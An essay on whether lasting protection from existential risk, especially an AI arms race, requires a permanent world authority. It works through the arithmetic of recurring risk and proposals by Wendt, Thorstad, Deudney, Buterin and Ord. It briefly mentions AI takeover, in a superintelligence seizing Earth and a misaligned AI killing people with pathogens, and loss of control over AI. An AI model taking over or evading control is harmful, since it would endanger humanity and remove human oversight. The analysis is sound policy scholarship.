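*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes how the idea returned to mainstream scholarship. Jebari and Adler make some of the strongest claims for it today. They argue that a "world system of governance" will probably emerge and would lower the risk of human extinction for a very long time, and they describe three mechanisms.

Such a system would make war between great powers less likely. On this view, only such a war would use enough weapons at once to threaten extinction, and even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan probably would not.

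A single world authority would also end the competition that makes great powers reckless in peacetime. The Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler expect a race for AI to encourage the same neglect of safety.

Finally, they argue that a world system could help countries cooperate on problems that none wants to pay for alone. It could tax or punish free riders and build enough trust for risky joint projects, such as deflecting asteroids. It could also free some of the money spent on armed forces, which came to $2.4 trillion worldwide in 2023.

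Jebari and Adler define a world system of governance as institutions that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority the parties see as legitimate, and greatly help cooperation. Much of the safety of such a system therefore follows from the definition, and the hard question is whether any real institution would do these things. The definition also covers everything from a centralised world state to a voluntary union of sovereign states, so it gives no reason to prefer a single authority.

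The argument draws on several theories of international relations, without choosing between them, to show that a world system would emerge and last. The boldest is from the political scientist Wendt (2003), who argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that people and groups want recognition as equals, not just security, and will fight to get it. Meanwhile, military competition makes weapons more destructive, until fighting becomes intolerable. States therefore move, with setbacks, from a war of all against all to accepting one another's sovereignty, then to settling disputes peacefully and defending one another against attack. The last stage is a world state with a monopoly on legitimate organised violence.

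Wendt's reason for the last step resembles the argument from the payoff table. Under collective defence each state keeps its sovereignty, so nobody has the right to stop it from leaving and rearming. Great powers may like that freedom, but Wendt expects weaker states and groups to acquire more destructive weapons, until the great powers find it too dangerous to refuse them equal standing.

Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, adds that the world state could be minimal. It would control decisions to use force and leave taxes, schools and culture to individual countries, which could even keep their own armies. As evidence that the world is moving this way, he cites an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago, compared with fewer than 200 states today. He also cites closer union in Europe and the great powers' habit of seeking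 UN approval for their wars. Since then, Britain has left the European Union and Russia has launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Wendt allows for setbacks, which makes his theory hard to test.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that little except death is beyond the power of human free will. Constructivists such as Wendt hold that ideas shape what states do, and people can change their ideas. Even if Wendt is right that a world state will come, it would probably come much too late to stop a race for advanced AI, since he guesses it will take 100 to 200 years.

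### A superintelligence in charge

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, bases the case for a single authority on the threat that easy nukes illustrate, which is that some technologies let small groups do enormous damage. Some scholars want states to respond with mass surveillance, but Torres argues that the same technologies are weakening states' ability to enforce the law. Torres concludes that the only plausible solution, "at least from our present vantage point", is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract.

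If such a machine worked, it would be a better enforcer than any committee of governments, since it could watch everywhere and act quickly. But states that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would have a very strong reason to race to build it, and the winner's machine might not be friendly. Torres sensibly concludes that researchers should prioritize the problem of controlling such a machine, but such research doesn't help states restrain one another while they are building it.

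### When competition chooses the future

Competition could also do lasting harm without a war or a disaster. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though no one had chosen this for humanity.

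Something similar could happen with digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Those that worked hardest or multiplied fastest would dominate, and others would lose any trait that did not help them compete. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might even lose conscious experience, leaving an economy that still runs but has nobody to enjoy the results.

Assadi thinks a world government could prevent this by banning practices that are profitable but that almost nobody wants in the long run. The two alternatives he gives are strong coordination among many independent powers and a defensive advantage so great that communities could ignore their competitors. If none of the three arises, he finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future. Suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of arising when the others have not. The chance that none arises is then 0.6 × 0.6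 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. Assadi uses this kind of calculation to show how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the danger, and does not defend particular numbers.

The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, are a good example of coordination without a central authority. In the 1970s they divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored one another and needed no outside enforcer. States have done something comparable by phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both cases were easier than AI, because cheating could not give one party control over all the others.

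### From single to permanent

Even if only a single authority could end an arms race, that authority might not need to be permanent. States would need it only while they gained more by racing than by holding back, and that can change. In 1951 six countries, including France and West Germany, agreed to put their coal and steel under a common authority to make another war between them impossible. The treaty expired in 2002 after fifty years, and France and Germany did not start arming against each other. The European Union had taken over the authority's work by then, so the case doesn't show whether peace would have lasted without a common institution, but it does show that an institution can outlast the rivalry it was created to contain.

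If any great power could close the authority or leave it, each could do so when racing looked most attractive. Requiring all the main rivals to agree before it closes would prevent this. In the payoff table, both states prefer holding back together to racing together, so they would agree to close the authority only if their interests had changed or one of them had made a mistake. This supports an authority that no single rival can remove, which is a much weaker requirement than permanence.

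The best reason to want more than this is that governments can misjudge their chances. Two governments might both vote to close the authority because each expected to win the race, and one of them would be wrong. A long notice period or a second vote some years later would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

The repeated game also does not support full permanence. An agreement unravels if everyone knows its last year, but it can survive some chance of ending each year. If states put that chance at 10 per cent, they value the agreement's future benefits a little less, but fairly patient states will still keep it. They need an agreement with no fixed end date, like the charters of many ordinary international bodies. Wendt himself says that a world state need not last for ever, since an outside shock could break it apart.

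Unchecked competition is a stronger reason for permanence, because selection would start again whenever the authority ended. Assadi points out that a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life. But he also says that stopping this competition may be impossible, or may create serious risks of its own. An authority that stopped it would have to control far more than AI development.

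### What is still unproved about AI

The payoff table may not describe AI. If leaders came to believe that whoever won a race to superintelligence would probably lose control of the AI, the payoff for racing alone might fall from 4 to 2. Each state would then still race if it thought the other was racing, but not otherwise. They would need reassurance more than punishment, and inspectors who reported to both sides might provide enough of it.

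Other governments may think AI is so useful, and its dangers so manageable, that everyone racing is better than everyone holding back. They would see no dilemma to solve, and only drawbacks in a world authority. President Trump's opposition to global AI rules may reflect a view like this. Anyone who wants such a government to accept an enforcer must first persuade it that the race is harmful.

It is also unclear how many states an agreement would need. If only the United States and China could build the most dangerous systems, a treaty between the two with good inspections might work for a while. The case for a worldwide body becomes stronger as the cost of AI falls and more countries, companies and groups can build such systems.

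Finally, the example assumes that a 2-point penalty can deter racing. If a state believed that winning would let it dominate the world, no fine or trade sanction would be large enough. The authority would have to find the project early and be able to shut it down inside a country with nuclear weapons before it succeeded. Baruch promised swift punishment when only one country had the bomb. Acting on the same promise against a nuclear-armed state today could start the war the authority was created to prevent.

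## The arithmetic of risks that recur

When a danger recurs every century, the long-run chance of catastrophe is much higher than the chance in any single century. This is the main quantitative reason for wanting lasting protection. Let *r* be the hazard rate, the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century if none has happened before. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − *r* and, if the hazard rate stays the same, through *n* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

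| Risk per century | Survives 1 century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 83% | 16% | 1 in 83 million | almost 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He does not expect the risk to stay that high, but if it did, humanity would have about a 16 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years or, as Jebari and Adler put it, an 84 per cent chance of disaster. If the risk were 1 per cent per century, the chance of lasting that long would be 90 per cent. But any constant risk above zero eventually leads to catastrophe, and a lower one only delays it.

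People who care about the distant future can be concerned with very long periods. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) points out that even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving for a billion years would require a risk below about two in a million per century. People alive today can affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they can do very little about the risk in the ten-thousandth. Thorstad therefore treats existential risk as a problem of coordination between generations, each of which has to do its part. A permanent authority would be an attempt to solve this problem by taking the choice away from later generations.

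An authority over AI would also leave the other risks in place. Ord puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century at about one in ten, more than half of his total of one in six. If an authority removed the AI risk forever and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 7 per cent a century, and the chance of surviving ten centuries would rise from 16 to 46 per cent. That is a big improvement but still far from existential security.

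Thorstad shows how much this background risk can matter by revising a well-known estimate of the benefits of preventing biological catastrophes. The estimate assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and in one version, saving a year of life cost $18 to $50. When he included a total existential risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, because many of the people saved from a plague would have died in some other catastrophe.

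### Risks that build up and risks that people run once

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to strike within the next two centuries than within the next century. A step risk comes from a transition that people go through once, like crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

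The formula above describes a state risk. A step risk is simpler to calculate. If the transition has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of getting through it, and that chance does not fall over time. An authority set up to manage the transition could shut down afterwards.

AI seems to involve both kinds of risk. Building the first superintelligence could be a step risk, especially if the change were quick and the resulting system could protect people from later dangers. But if dangerous AI systems stayed within many people's reach, they would pose a state risk, because every year somebody might misuse one or lose control of it. The falling cost of computation makes this more likely.

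There could also be a long series of steps, each a new generation of AI with its own danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) analyses this possibility in an economic model. If each new technology has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, the pace of development doesn't change the total risk, and people can reduce it only by stopping before the later technologies or by making each one safer. An endless series of steps has the same arithmetic as a state risk, except that *n* counts technologies instead of centuries. The series would end if humanity reached technological maturity.

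An authority can also turn a step risk into a state risk. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and that fifty years of research would reduce this to 5 per cent. A ban would postpone the transition, but each decade would bring a 1 per cent chance that the ban failed disastrously or some other catastrophe struck. Assume that a successful transition would end all these dangers. Going ahead now would then give an 80 per cent chance of survival, and waiting fifty years would give about 90 per cent (0.99⁵ × 0.95). If the ban never ended, the chance of having survived would drop below 80 per cent within 230 years and keep falling.

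These numbers are made up, but they show why a step risk supports a long-lived authority more than a permanent one. A permanent authority could lift the ban and license the transition once the research was good enough, but if it refused, nobody could force it to.

### An illustration: an authority that might end

To see how much it matters if an authority could end while the danger continues, suppose for illustration that the risk of existential catastrophe is 10 per cent a century without an authority and 1 per cent with one. The authority operates for the whole first century, and at the end of each century it may have some chance of ending.

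| Authority | Survival after 10 centuries | Survival after 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.003% |
| 10% chance each century of ending for good | 68% | 0.02% |
| 10% chance each century of ending, but states rebuild it a century later | 84% | 16% |
| 1% chance each century of ending for good | 88% | 15% |
| Never ends | 90% | 37% |

The 68 per cent is the sum of the chances of two outcomes. In the first, humanity and the authority both last ten centuries. The chance that both last any one century is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, so the chance that both last ten is 0.891¹⁰, or about 32 per cent. In the second, which has a 37 per cent chance, the authority ends during that time but humanity survives all ten centuries. The two figures add up to 69 rather than 68 because of rounding.

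Over ten centuries, the authority that might end for good provides about 60 per cent of the benefit of one that never ends. Over a hundred centuries it provides almost none, because it will almost certainly have ended early and left humanity facing the full risk for most of that time.

But the calculation favours continuous protection, which can come from more than one institution. Two authorities that each lasted five centuries, with no gap between them, would give the same 90 per cent chance of survival as a single authority that lasted ten. Short gaps are tolerable too. One unprotected century, whenever it comes, lowers the chance of survival by about 9 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. In the third row of the table, the authority fails as often as in the second, but states rebuild it, so humanity is about 800 times more likely to survive a hundred centuries.

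The illustration favours the permanent authority by assuming that the authority creates no danger of its own, so it ignores the risk of capture. The 10 per cent chance of ending is a guess, since real institutions have lasted for very different lengths of time.

### What lasting protection is worth

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses similar arithmetic to ask how valuable it is to reduce existential risk. He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the risk per century never changes. The value of the future is then the value of each century multiplied by the chance that humanity survives it, added up without end:

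*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20 per cent the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

Suppose that an authority removed all risk for one century and then disappeared. Humanity would be sure of surviving that century, and would then face the same prospects it faces today. The value of the future would therefore rise from *V* to *v* + *V*, a gain of *v*, the value of one century. By the same reasoning, removing all risk for *N* centuries adds only the value of *N* centuries. An authority that prevented every existential catastrophe for a thousand years would be worth ten centuries of human life, whether the original risk was 20 per cent or 1 per cent.

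The size of the risk makes no difference, which seems strange. Harris gives an intuitive explanation in *Summary*, an outline of a later version of the paper. If the risk is high, humanity probably won't last long after the protection ends, and if the risk is low, the protection probably wasn't needed.

Protection that lasts forever can be worth far more. If an authority cut the risk by a fraction *f* in every century, the gain would be *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*, which grows without limit as *f* approaches 1. But the authority would have to be very effective as well as permanent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century, and even a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth just 45 centuries.

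In the illustration above, the future is worth 9 centuries without an authority and 99 with one that never ends. If the authority has a 10 per cent chance of ending for good each century, the future is worth about 17. Such an authority does well over ten centuries but provides only about 9 per cent of the long-run gain from a permanent one. If states always rebuilt it a century after it ended, the future would be worth about 54 centuries. So people who care mainly about the very long run have a much stronger reason to want permanence, or at least reliable rebuilding, than people who care about the next thousand years.

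Thorstad also considers what happens if later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones, perhaps because more people are alive and they live better. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20 per cent, and 495 times as much when it is 2 per cent. Growth adds much more when the risk is low because humanity is more likely to survive into the more valuable centuries.

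The model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, which is a weakness when assessing a permanent authority. In the model, an authority that became a permanent tyranny but kept everyone alive would count as a complete success.

### The time of perils

A temporary authority looks far better if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" between inventing technologies that could destroy it and learning to control them. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall and stay low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

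Thorstad adds this to the model by supposing that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and a much lower *q* afterwards. The value of the future becomes

*V* = [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] × *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)ᴺ × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

This is a weighted average of the value of a world that is always dangerous and the value of a safe one. The weight on the safe world, (1 − *r*)ᴺ, is the chance that humanity survives long enough to reach it.

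In this model, reducing risk now can be very valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period. If that period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only three, because humanity has little more than a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long. If the period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1 per cent, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. Harris summarises the requirement as a dangerous period shorter than fifty centuries and a later risk below 1 per cent a century.

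Whether an authority needs to be permanent depends on why the danger ends. Suppose the danger in the earlier illustration would pass after three centuries with or without an authority, leaving a risk of 0.01 per cent a century. An authority that lasted just those three centuries would raise the chance of reaching safety from 73 to 97 per cent, which would be worth about 2,400 centuries of human life. If the risk never falls, a permanent authority adds only 90 centuries. If the danger will pass anyway, a temporary authority can do nearly as much good as a permanent one.

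If the danger falls only because an authority is suppressing it, the time of perils would start again when the authority closed. Anyone who cites the hypothesis in favour of a temporary authority therefore has to explain what would keep the risk low afterwards.

Thorstad doubts that anyone has explained this well. People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will presumably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains in much detail how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only about one in ten thousand this century. It might not protect them from a superintelligence, because one that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars too.

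He leaves out the explanation that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says it raises questions too difficult to settle in one paper. This explanation is the closest to a permanent AI authority, so his scepticism about the others leaves open whether such an authority could bring lasting safety.

### Whether institutions could last long enough

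Thorstad accepts that people might found international institutions that reduce existential risk for several centuries, but he does not think those institutions could do so for much longer. Without a time of perils, reducing risk would be astronomically valuable only if today's institutions "stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence", which he finds hard to believe.

This is a good objection to the largest claims about the value of an authority, but it does less damage to the case for having one at all. In his own model, protecting humanity completely for a thousand years is worth a thousand years of human civilisation, which would be an enormous achievement by ordinary standards. A government deciding whether to support an authority does not need to believe it would last a million years.

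An authority's effects could also outlast it. It might spend two centuries developing better defences against engineered diseases or finding reliable ways to control AI systems, and people would still have that knowledge after it closed. The risk would then stay lower than before. The model allows for this only through the time of perils, in which some lasting change keeps later risk down. An authority could bring about that change.

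Jebari and Adler defend the hypothesis more directly by arguing that a world system of governance would end the time of perils. Thorstad had considered a version of this idea, in which a world government would value everyone's survival while a national government values mainly that of its own citizens. But China and India each have more than 15 per cent of the world's people, and the United States has about 4 per cent. He estimated that uniting the large countries would therefore make reducing existential risk only about twenty times as important to whoever was in charge, which is too small a change to make the risk negligible.

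Jebari and Adler reply that he has the mechanism wrong. They argue that a world system would reduce risk by making wars and arms races less likely, whether or not its leaders cared more about extinction than today's leaders do. This seems right, because in the prisoner's dilemma both states already want to avoid the race but lack a way to trust each other.

Jebari and Adler also accept that a world system that fell apart after a few centuries might not end the time of perils. To argue that one could last, they cite Wendt's claim that only a world state is stable, Francis Fukuyama's argument that liberal democracy meets human needs better than any rival and so should endure, and Daniel Deudney's view that states could keep a lasting check on one another's most destructive weapons, at least while all of them are on Earth. These three disagree about what the system would look like, and none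 can point to a worldwide system that has lasted. Jebari and Adler claim only that the coming centuries, and perhaps millennia, would probably be survivable, and do not claim to have shown that civilisation could last a billion years.

Bostrom thinks surveillance technology could make a singleton perpetually stable. If he is right, past institutions may be a poor guide to how long a global AI authority could last, but the same technology would make a bad authority last just as long.

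### Risk that falls as the world gets richer

These calculations change if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it starts at 10 per cent and halves every century. The chance that humanity survives forever is then about 81 per cent, even though the risk never reaches zero. But the risk has to fall fast enough. If it fell to a half of its starting level in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, humanity would still have a 59 per cent chance of lasting a hundred centuries, but a catastrophe would eventually be certain. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner put it, long-term survival is possible only if the risk, added up over all of time, is finite.

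They give an economic reason why risk might fall quickly enough. In their model, technology raises the amount people could consume, *A*, but also makes the world more dangerous. A planner, who can be thought of as a government acting for everybody, can reduce the danger by letting people consume only a share *x* of that amount and giving up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is a constant multiplied by *A*ᵅ*x*ᵝ, where α sets how fast technology raises the danger and β sets how well sacrifices reduce it. They assume β is greater than α, so people could lower the risk by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

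While people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable to them, so the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the risk rises. As they get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less and staying alive matters more. The planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and the risk eventually falls. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern in pollution.

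In the model, whether humanity has a chance of surviving forever depends on γ, a measure of how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. The risk falls fast enough if γ is above 1; otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a value of 1.5, based on other economists' estimates. In their simulation, the risk today is about 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent a century, and starts to fall after about 25 years. This gives humanity about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

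A richer world would still need regulation. In the simulation, technology becomes more dangerous every year, and the risk falls only because the planner gives up an ever larger share of possible consumption for safety. If all this safety policy stopped a century from now, the risk would jump to about 0.7 per cent a year, seven times today's level. If it stopped after two centuries, the risk would jump to more than 5 per cent a year. Protection would be needed for as long as the dangerous technologies existed, and a later lapse would do more harm.

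In the model, richer later generations would want strict safety rules more than the founders did, so they would have little reason to abolish them. This removes one reason for forcing protection on those generations. If members could close the authority, they would still choose to keep it, so permanence would add nothing for a planner who chooses well.

Real governments do not act like such planners. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objects that states spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that they may do so however rich they become. An arms race could therefore keep the risk high even in a very wealthy world. In that case, an authority that no single rival could remove would still be useful, even if everyone had become more willing to pay for safety.

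Thorstad raised other doubts about an earlier version of the model, in which the risk came from consumption. He pointed out that people worry more about technologies such as engineered pathogens and AI than about consumption, and that safety research can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth, for example, could also be used to steer one towards it. He added that safety is a global public good, which countries tend to leave to one another. In the newer version the danger comes from technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this version answers his criticism, but they still assume good policy and say that bad policy could overturn their results. Aschenbrenner had warned in an early draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rose steeply with the size of the economy while research became much less productive.

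Under this model, an authority that stopped all progress would leave the world exposed forever to any dangerous technologies that already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924 over and over. The risk might be lower than today's at the start, but each time people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century, and sooner or later one would end badly. Their revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually positive and may be high. This counts against a permanent authority that interpreted its mandate as stopping technological change in general. It is not an argument against restricting AI, since the paper discusses technology as a whole and supports well-targeted safety measures.

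### Uncertainty about the hazard rate

The calculations so far have treated *r* as known, but nobody knows its value. Suppose experts think it equally likely that the risk is 20 per cent a century or 0.01 per cent. The average is about 10 per cent, which would give humanity a 0.003 per cent chance of surviving a hundred centuries. The real chance is close to 50 per cent, because humanity will almost certainly not last that long if the risk is 20 per cent, but almost certainly will if it is 0.01 per cent. Using the average risk in the formula can therefore greatly understate the chance of long-term survival.

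People can also learn which possibility is true. If humanity survived ten centuries without an authority, the chance that the risk had been low all along would rise from 50 to about 90 per cent. The average estimate of the risk would drop from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent a century, although the danger had not changed. A generation that learned this might reasonably decide that it didn't need an authority, or could close the one it had.

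But an authority that works well makes this much harder to learn. Suppose it reduced the risk by nine-tenths, whether that risk was high or low. Ten safe centuries would then have a probability of 82 per cent if the underlying risk was high and almost 100 per cent if it was low. Living through them should therefore raise people's confidence that the underlying risk was low only from 50 to about 55 per cent. They would know little more than the founders did about whether they still needed the authority.

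Uncertainty removes the need for permanence only if people can learn about the underlying danger in some other way. They could study accidents that the authority caught in time, test dangerous systems under controlled conditions, or relax some of the rules in stages and observe the results. A removable authority could be required to publish what it found, whereas a permanent one might do so voluntarily, but nobody outside it could force it to disclose its failures and near misses.

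## Whether lasting safety requires a permanent authority

Anyone who claims that lasting safety requires a permanent authority has to show that nothing else could keep the risk low. Some opponents want states to restrain one another without a world state, and some hope that better defences will make the danger manageable. Others would accept a world authority only until AI is safe, or would prefer a constitution for humanity to a government.

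### Mutual restraint without a world state

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks a world state is the wrong answer to nuclear weapons. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection both from war between states and from any government strong enough to kill its own citizens at will. A world state might end the wars but become a tyranny that nobody could escape. The one-worlders of the 1940s knew this and proposed many checks and balances, but Deudney writes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024) that none seemed strong enough to rely on.

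His alternative starts with disarmament, so that nobody, including the union that states would form for this purpose, would have nuclear weapons ready to use. Members would declare all their plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which he says would roughly fill a high-school gymnasium, and would stop making plutonium. They could keep the means to rebuild bombs at heavily defended sites. These sites would be alike in every country and open to the other members' monitors. If one state began to rearm, the others would see it and could rearm too. The aim is to "lengthen the fuse", so that any government wanting to use a bomb would first have to build one.

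More than one authority would have to approve any use of the weapons. One idea from *Bounding Power* is for a global agency to hold part of the launch codes. States would change their own constitutions to match, and leaders who broke the rules would be personally liable under criminal law. There would be no general enforcer, and any member could withdraw.

*On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney, 2016) adds that the traditional routes to a world state are closed. States used to form when one group conquered the others or when an outside enemy drove them to unite. Nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a rival but hard to conquer one, and the Earth has no outside enemy.

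For AI, states could open their largest data centres to rivals' inspectors and require several parties to approve the biggest training runs. But if a state broke away, the others would have much less time to respond. A state that left the nuclear union would still have to build its bombs, whereas a state that had kept a copy of a dangerous model could use it the same day. Deudney also wants states to open their weapons laboratories to one another, as the physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1950. Opening AI laboratories might reassure rivals, but it could also teach them how to build the dangerous system.

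In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig argues that great powers would never accept Deudney's model. In 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against Soviet cheating was not good enough. Stalin worried about who would run the inspections, since only the United States had the people and the armed forces to do it. Craig expects Russia and China to reject an American-led system for the same reason. He adds that any body able to find every hidden bomb would need so much power that it would become the hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid. Craig instead proposes a world state with a monopoly of force.

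Craig takes the risk of tyranny seriously but offers no way to prevent it. Great powers would have more reason to refuse a world state than to refuse Deudney's union. Craig's point about hidden weapons is harder to answer, and it applies more strongly to AI, because a model can fit on a few disks and gives off no radiation.

Recent history also gives some support to defenders of a permanent authority. Since about 2000 the United States has withdrawn from several landmark arms treaties, and much of the arms control system that ended the Cold War has broken down. Critics say this shows that arms control failed. Deudney replies that the treaties reduced the danger and that states failed to maintain them. A defender of a permanent authority can accept this and still object that a system that works only while states maintain it will not last.

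States may well keep it up for longer than this suggests. Jebari and Adler cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who argues that international institutions are harder to create than to maintain, so states tend to keep the ones they have. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the law professor Ilya Somin argues that a few major powers can often solve a global problem by themselves. Each knows that the arrangement will probably collapse if it stops doing its share, so it has little reason to free ride. But he admits that he cannot rule out some grave danger that only a world government could solve. His argument also depends on few states or groups being involved, and the falling cost of AI would add more.

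Deudney's model of mutual restraint would also require humanity to give up space settlement for a long time, a condition he sets out in *Dark Skies* (2020). He thinks independent colonies in space would become dangerous rivals, and that the Earth would have to unite under a hierarchical government to defend itself. In a review of the book, Perkovich (2022) quotes him as writing that "our best strategy is to stay home". According to the forum post *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he also thinks people on Earth could not stop distant colonies from building unfriendly AI. A permanent authority would face the same problem, since it could not control colonies beyond its reach either.

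### Defences that close vulnerabilities

Another approach is to make dangerous technologies less dangerous. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls for people to speed up technology in general, but especially technology that is better for defence than for attack. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. When he first proposed the idea, Unchained explained that he sees these qualities as linked, because a society with strong defences and no central power is harder to attack and so easier to keep democratic.

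Disease control shows how safety could last without a permanent authority. If each infected person passes a pathogen to four others on average, the outbreak will shrink once people cut transmission by more than three-quarters, because each patient then infects fewer than one other person. Clean indoor air, germ-killing lamps and good masks could help achieve that cut, and the people running each building could provide them without permission from a world authority. For a pathogen that each patient passes to ten people, the cut would have to exceed nine-tenths. People would also need to install the equipment before an attack and maintain it for generations.

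In July 2025 Buterin used this reasoning to criticise *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with engineered pathogens. He objected that the AI's abilities grow enormously in the story while everyone else's defences barely improve. This is a fair criticism of many disaster stories, but it doesn't show that defence will always keep up.

Bostrom proposed favouring protective technology in 2002, before d/acc, under the name "differential technological development". He stresses that the order of inventions matters even if people will eventually make all of them. Ideally a defence arrives before the weapon it counters, or soon enough afterwards that other measures or luck can protect people in the meantime, though some weapons may always keep their advantage over defences.

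In addition to defence, Buterin would support a global "soft pause" button if he became convinced that the world needed something stronger than liability rules, Bitcoinist reported. The most powerful AI chips would need fresh signatures every week from several international bodies. In an emergency, the bodies could withhold the signatures to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The signatures would apply to all the machines or none, so the bodies could not switch off a rival's chips and leave their own running.

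This proposal weakens the argument that protection which can lapse will fail at the wrong moment. If one of the signing bodies collapsed, the chips would stop working, which would halt dangerous AI at least until somebody made chips without the lock or learned to train the same model on ordinary ones. A removable authority with controls like these could protect the world for months or years after it closed, but not for centuries.

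### A temporary authority and the long reflection

An authority could also hold back dangerous AI until researchers knew how to make it safe, and then give up its powers. Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill hope people would use this safety for a "long reflection". They would spend perhaps centuries debating what kind of future is worth having, and would avoid irreversible choices until they were confident about them. MacAskill doubts the world will ever manage this in full. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he suggests aiming for a world that stays diverse enough for its moral views to improve.

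A temporary authority would need a test for whether AI was safe enough for it to close. Somebody else would have to apply that test, because officials who lose their powers when the work is finished have a reason to keep finding more work. The authority would also have to be weak enough for others to close but strong enough to stop a great power from building dangerous AI in the meantime.

A defender of a permanent authority can object that the reflection would need protection. If one country used advanced AI to dominate the world while the others were still debating, their conclusions would not matter. MacAskill acknowledges that people may have to lock in some institutions first to stop anyone from permanently locking in the world's values, which he calls the "lock-in paradox." Robin Hanson argued in a 2021 blog post that irreversible change happens all the time through millions of ordinary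 choices, so preventing it for centuries would take far more intrusive global control than preventing a few specific disasters.

Hanson's objection is strong if people have to postpone every lasting change, but much weaker if the guard has to prevent only existential catastrophes and lasting domination by one group. Even then, people might need the guard for a very long time, because nobody can predict when a debate about values will end.

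But the long reflection is also a reason not to make the authority permanent. Whether a world authority should exist, and how much power it should have, are among the most important questions people would want to discuss. If the founders had made the authority impossible to remove, they would have settled part of that debate before it began.

### A constitution for humanity

In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that states might adopt a constitution for humanity that made safeguarding the future a paramount duty and provided funding and enforcement for it. The constitution would go beyond any existing international law but stop well short of a world government. As an earlier step, he proposes that international law punish people who deliberately or recklessly create unnecessary risks of extinction.

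Such a constitution could work through national institutions if every country wrote the duty into its own law, as Deudney proposes for nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to build a forbidden AI system would then first have to get past its own courts and officials. Repealing the duty would take time and give other countries warning. This would help much less in countries where the government controls the courts than in those with independent judges.

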